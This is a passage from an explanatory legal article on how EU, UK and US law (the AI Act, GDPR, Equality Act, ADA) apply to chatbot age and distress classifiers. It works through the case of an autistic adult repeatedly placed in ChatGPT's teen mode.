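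The Act also has special rules on emotion recognition, but they probably don't cover ordinary chat. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission explained that inferring emotion from written text doesn't use biometric data, but inferring it from the way someone types does. A classifier that only interpreted the words "I can't do this" would therefore be outside the definition, though it could be covered if it also measured pauses between keystrokes or a tremble in the voice.

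Even then, the ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality and human oversight. Companies must also tell people that the system is operating. A company could therefore face stricter rules for detecting sadness in a voice than for detecting it in AAVE text, although the evidence of unequal errors is stronger for text.

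The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and delaying the duties for high-risk systems. The broader permission could make it easier to audit age and distress classifiers for unequal errors.

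### Health data and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in a modified form, gives extra protection to data about health, including mental health. A company needs a special legal ground to process this data, such as the person's explicit consent.

The GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data also covers inferences. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) that the protection applies to information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, and in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that it applies even if the information is incorrect. A vulnerability flag for suicidal intent or psychosis is therefore very likely to be health data, even when it is a false alarm. An age prediction usually isn't, unless the system relies on something like the user's questions about ADHD medication.

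Finding a legal ground for distress flags can be hard. The ground for protecting someone's life applies only when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Explicit consent would suit OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which adults set up in advance, better than a classifier that runs on everyone. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 adds a ground for safeguarding children and adults at risk, which can apply when the company can't reasonably get consent or when asking for it would undermine the protection.

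The GDPR also gives people a right to object when a company justifies processing their data by its own "legitimate interests". The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Child protection could be such a ground, but the company must weigh it against the individual's situation. In February 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, wrote that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible".

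The GDPR separately restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human review and contest the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company might not escape the rule by adding a reviewer who approves almost every flag.

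Regulators' guidelines on "significant" effects mention effects on people's choices, long-lasting consequences and exclusion. A crisis banner is very unlikely to qualify, a closed Claude account is more likely to, and teen mode is somewhere in between. The UK relaxed its version of the rule on automated decisions in February 2026, when changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Companies there can now make most significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, but decisions that use health data still face tighter limits.

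### Disability and race discrimination

The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers businesses that provide services to the public. Indirect discrimination occurs when a company applies a rule to everyone that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The company can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Protecting children is clearly a legitimate aim, so the main question in a dispute would probably be whether the company could have protected them with fewer false alarms.

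The Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants don't need to show why the disadvantage occurs. In that case, Black and minority ethnic candidates and older candidates passed a civil service test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The ruling helps claimants when a company keeps its model secret, but they still need statistics to prove that the gap exists.

The Act also requires reasonable adjustments when a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, meaning one that is more than minor or trivial. Service providers must plan these adjustments in advance rather than wait for a complaint. For an age check, an adjustment might be human review or a way to prove age without a selfie.

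In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits places of public accommodation from using eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary. It also requires reasonable modifications. But the places it lists are businesses like hotels, shops and theatres, and courts disagree about whether it covers companies that exist only online. In 2012, a federal court in Massachusetts allowed an ADA case against Netflix to proceed. In *Cullen v. Netflix* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the ADA didn't apply to Netflix, because its service had no connection to a physical place. ChatGPT has no such connection either, so the outcome of a claim against OpenAI could depend on where the user sues.

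Dialect and language have weaker protection than disability. The Equality Act protects race, which includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, but it doesn't list language. In *Gwynedd County Council v Jones* (1986), an appeal tribunal ruled that speaking Welsh or English could not by itself divide Welsh people into two racial groups. An AAVE speaker or a second-language writer would therefore have to show that misreading their style puts people of a particular race or national origin at a disadvantage.

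Some laws list language as a protected characteristic. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does, but it mainly binds governments and EU institutions. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses and lists "primary language", but claimants generally have to prove intentional discrimination unless the conduct also violates the Americans with Disabilities Act. Intent would be hard to prove if a model had accidentally learned to associate language learners' mistakes with being a child.

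Dialect seldom appears in the law. In 1979, a federal court in Michigan ordered the Ann Arbor school district to take account of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) when teaching children to read. The judge relied on a law about language barriers in education, so the ruling doesn't extend to chat assistants. Still, it shows that a court can treat AAVE as a real variety of English that an institution has to understand.

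### An autistic adult in teen mode

A 27-year-old autistic woman who grew up in Brazil now lives in London and writes fluent English. Three times in a year, ChatGPT moves her into teen mode and then, after a later prediction, moves her out again. She doesn't want to give Persona her ID or a face scan.

Her strongest claims are under data protection law. She can demand a copy of the age information OpenAI holds about her, ask the company to correct it, and object to further predictions by emailing the address OpenAI provides. If OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, it can't refuse her objection simply because she hasn't verified her age. It would have to explain why its need to predict her age outweighs her interests after three reversals. She may still lose, because OpenAI has a strong interest in protecting teenagers and can ask for reasonable proof that she is an adult.

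It is uncertain whether teen mode affects her significantly enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply. She keeps her account and can still ask most questions. But repeated changes over a year are more serious than a single mistake. Her claim would be stronger if she had lost access to something she needed for work, or if the provider had closed her account, as Anthropic might.

Her claim for reasonable adjustments has a sound legal basis, because autism can count as a disability under the Equality Act if its effects on daily life are substantial and long-term. But OpenAI could argue that verifying once would end the problem and that she is refusing because of privacy, not autism. She would have a much better case if the selfie process itself were inaccessible to her because of her disability, as it partly was for Seamus. She could then ask OpenAI to accept another form of proof.

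An indirect discrimination claim is legally plausible, but the current evidence for it is weak. She would need to show that ChatGPT puts autistic adults, or adults of her national origin, in teen mode more often than other adults. Nobody has published such a comparison, and OpenAI's listed signals don't include writing style. If an audit found a large gap, under *Essop* she would not have to explain why it exists, and OpenAI would have to justify the practice.

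Her case would be even harder if the system failed mainly for autistic people who write in a second language. The Equality Act contains a provision on combined discrimination, but no government has brought it into force, and it would cover only direct discrimination. She would probably have to argue disability and race separately, and the average error rate for each group could hide the problem.

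She could also claim that OpenAI treated her unfavourably because of something arising from her disability, such as very literal writing. This claim doesn't require statistics about other autistic people, but she would have to prove that her writing caused the flags. OpenAI would have a defence if it didn't know about her disability and couldn't reasonably have known. Courts haven't yet tested whether a company "knows" something that a user has told only its chatbot.

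The EU AI Act would probably not help her even if she moved to Lisbon, because teen mode doesn't exploit her vulnerability and a prediction from text isn't emotion recognition. If she moved to California, her ADA claim would be weak because ChatGPT has no physical premises. From 2027, her best argument there might be under the state's age-signal law, that her phone identifies her as an adult and OpenAI's prediction isn't clear and convincing evidence otherwise. She may not be able to enforce that law herself, because only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under it.

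No published judgment or regulator's decision appears to address facts like hers. In the closest British case, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to the Uber Eats app after its facial checks failed to recognise him. He brought a race discrimination claim with support from the UK's equality regulator. Uber Eats settled in 2024, so the tribunal never decided whether the software had discriminated.

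Privacy regulators have also acted against companies for failing to identify vulnerable users. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because it had no effective way to keep children out. A company that responds by estimating every user's age will have to justify those estimates under the same privacy law.
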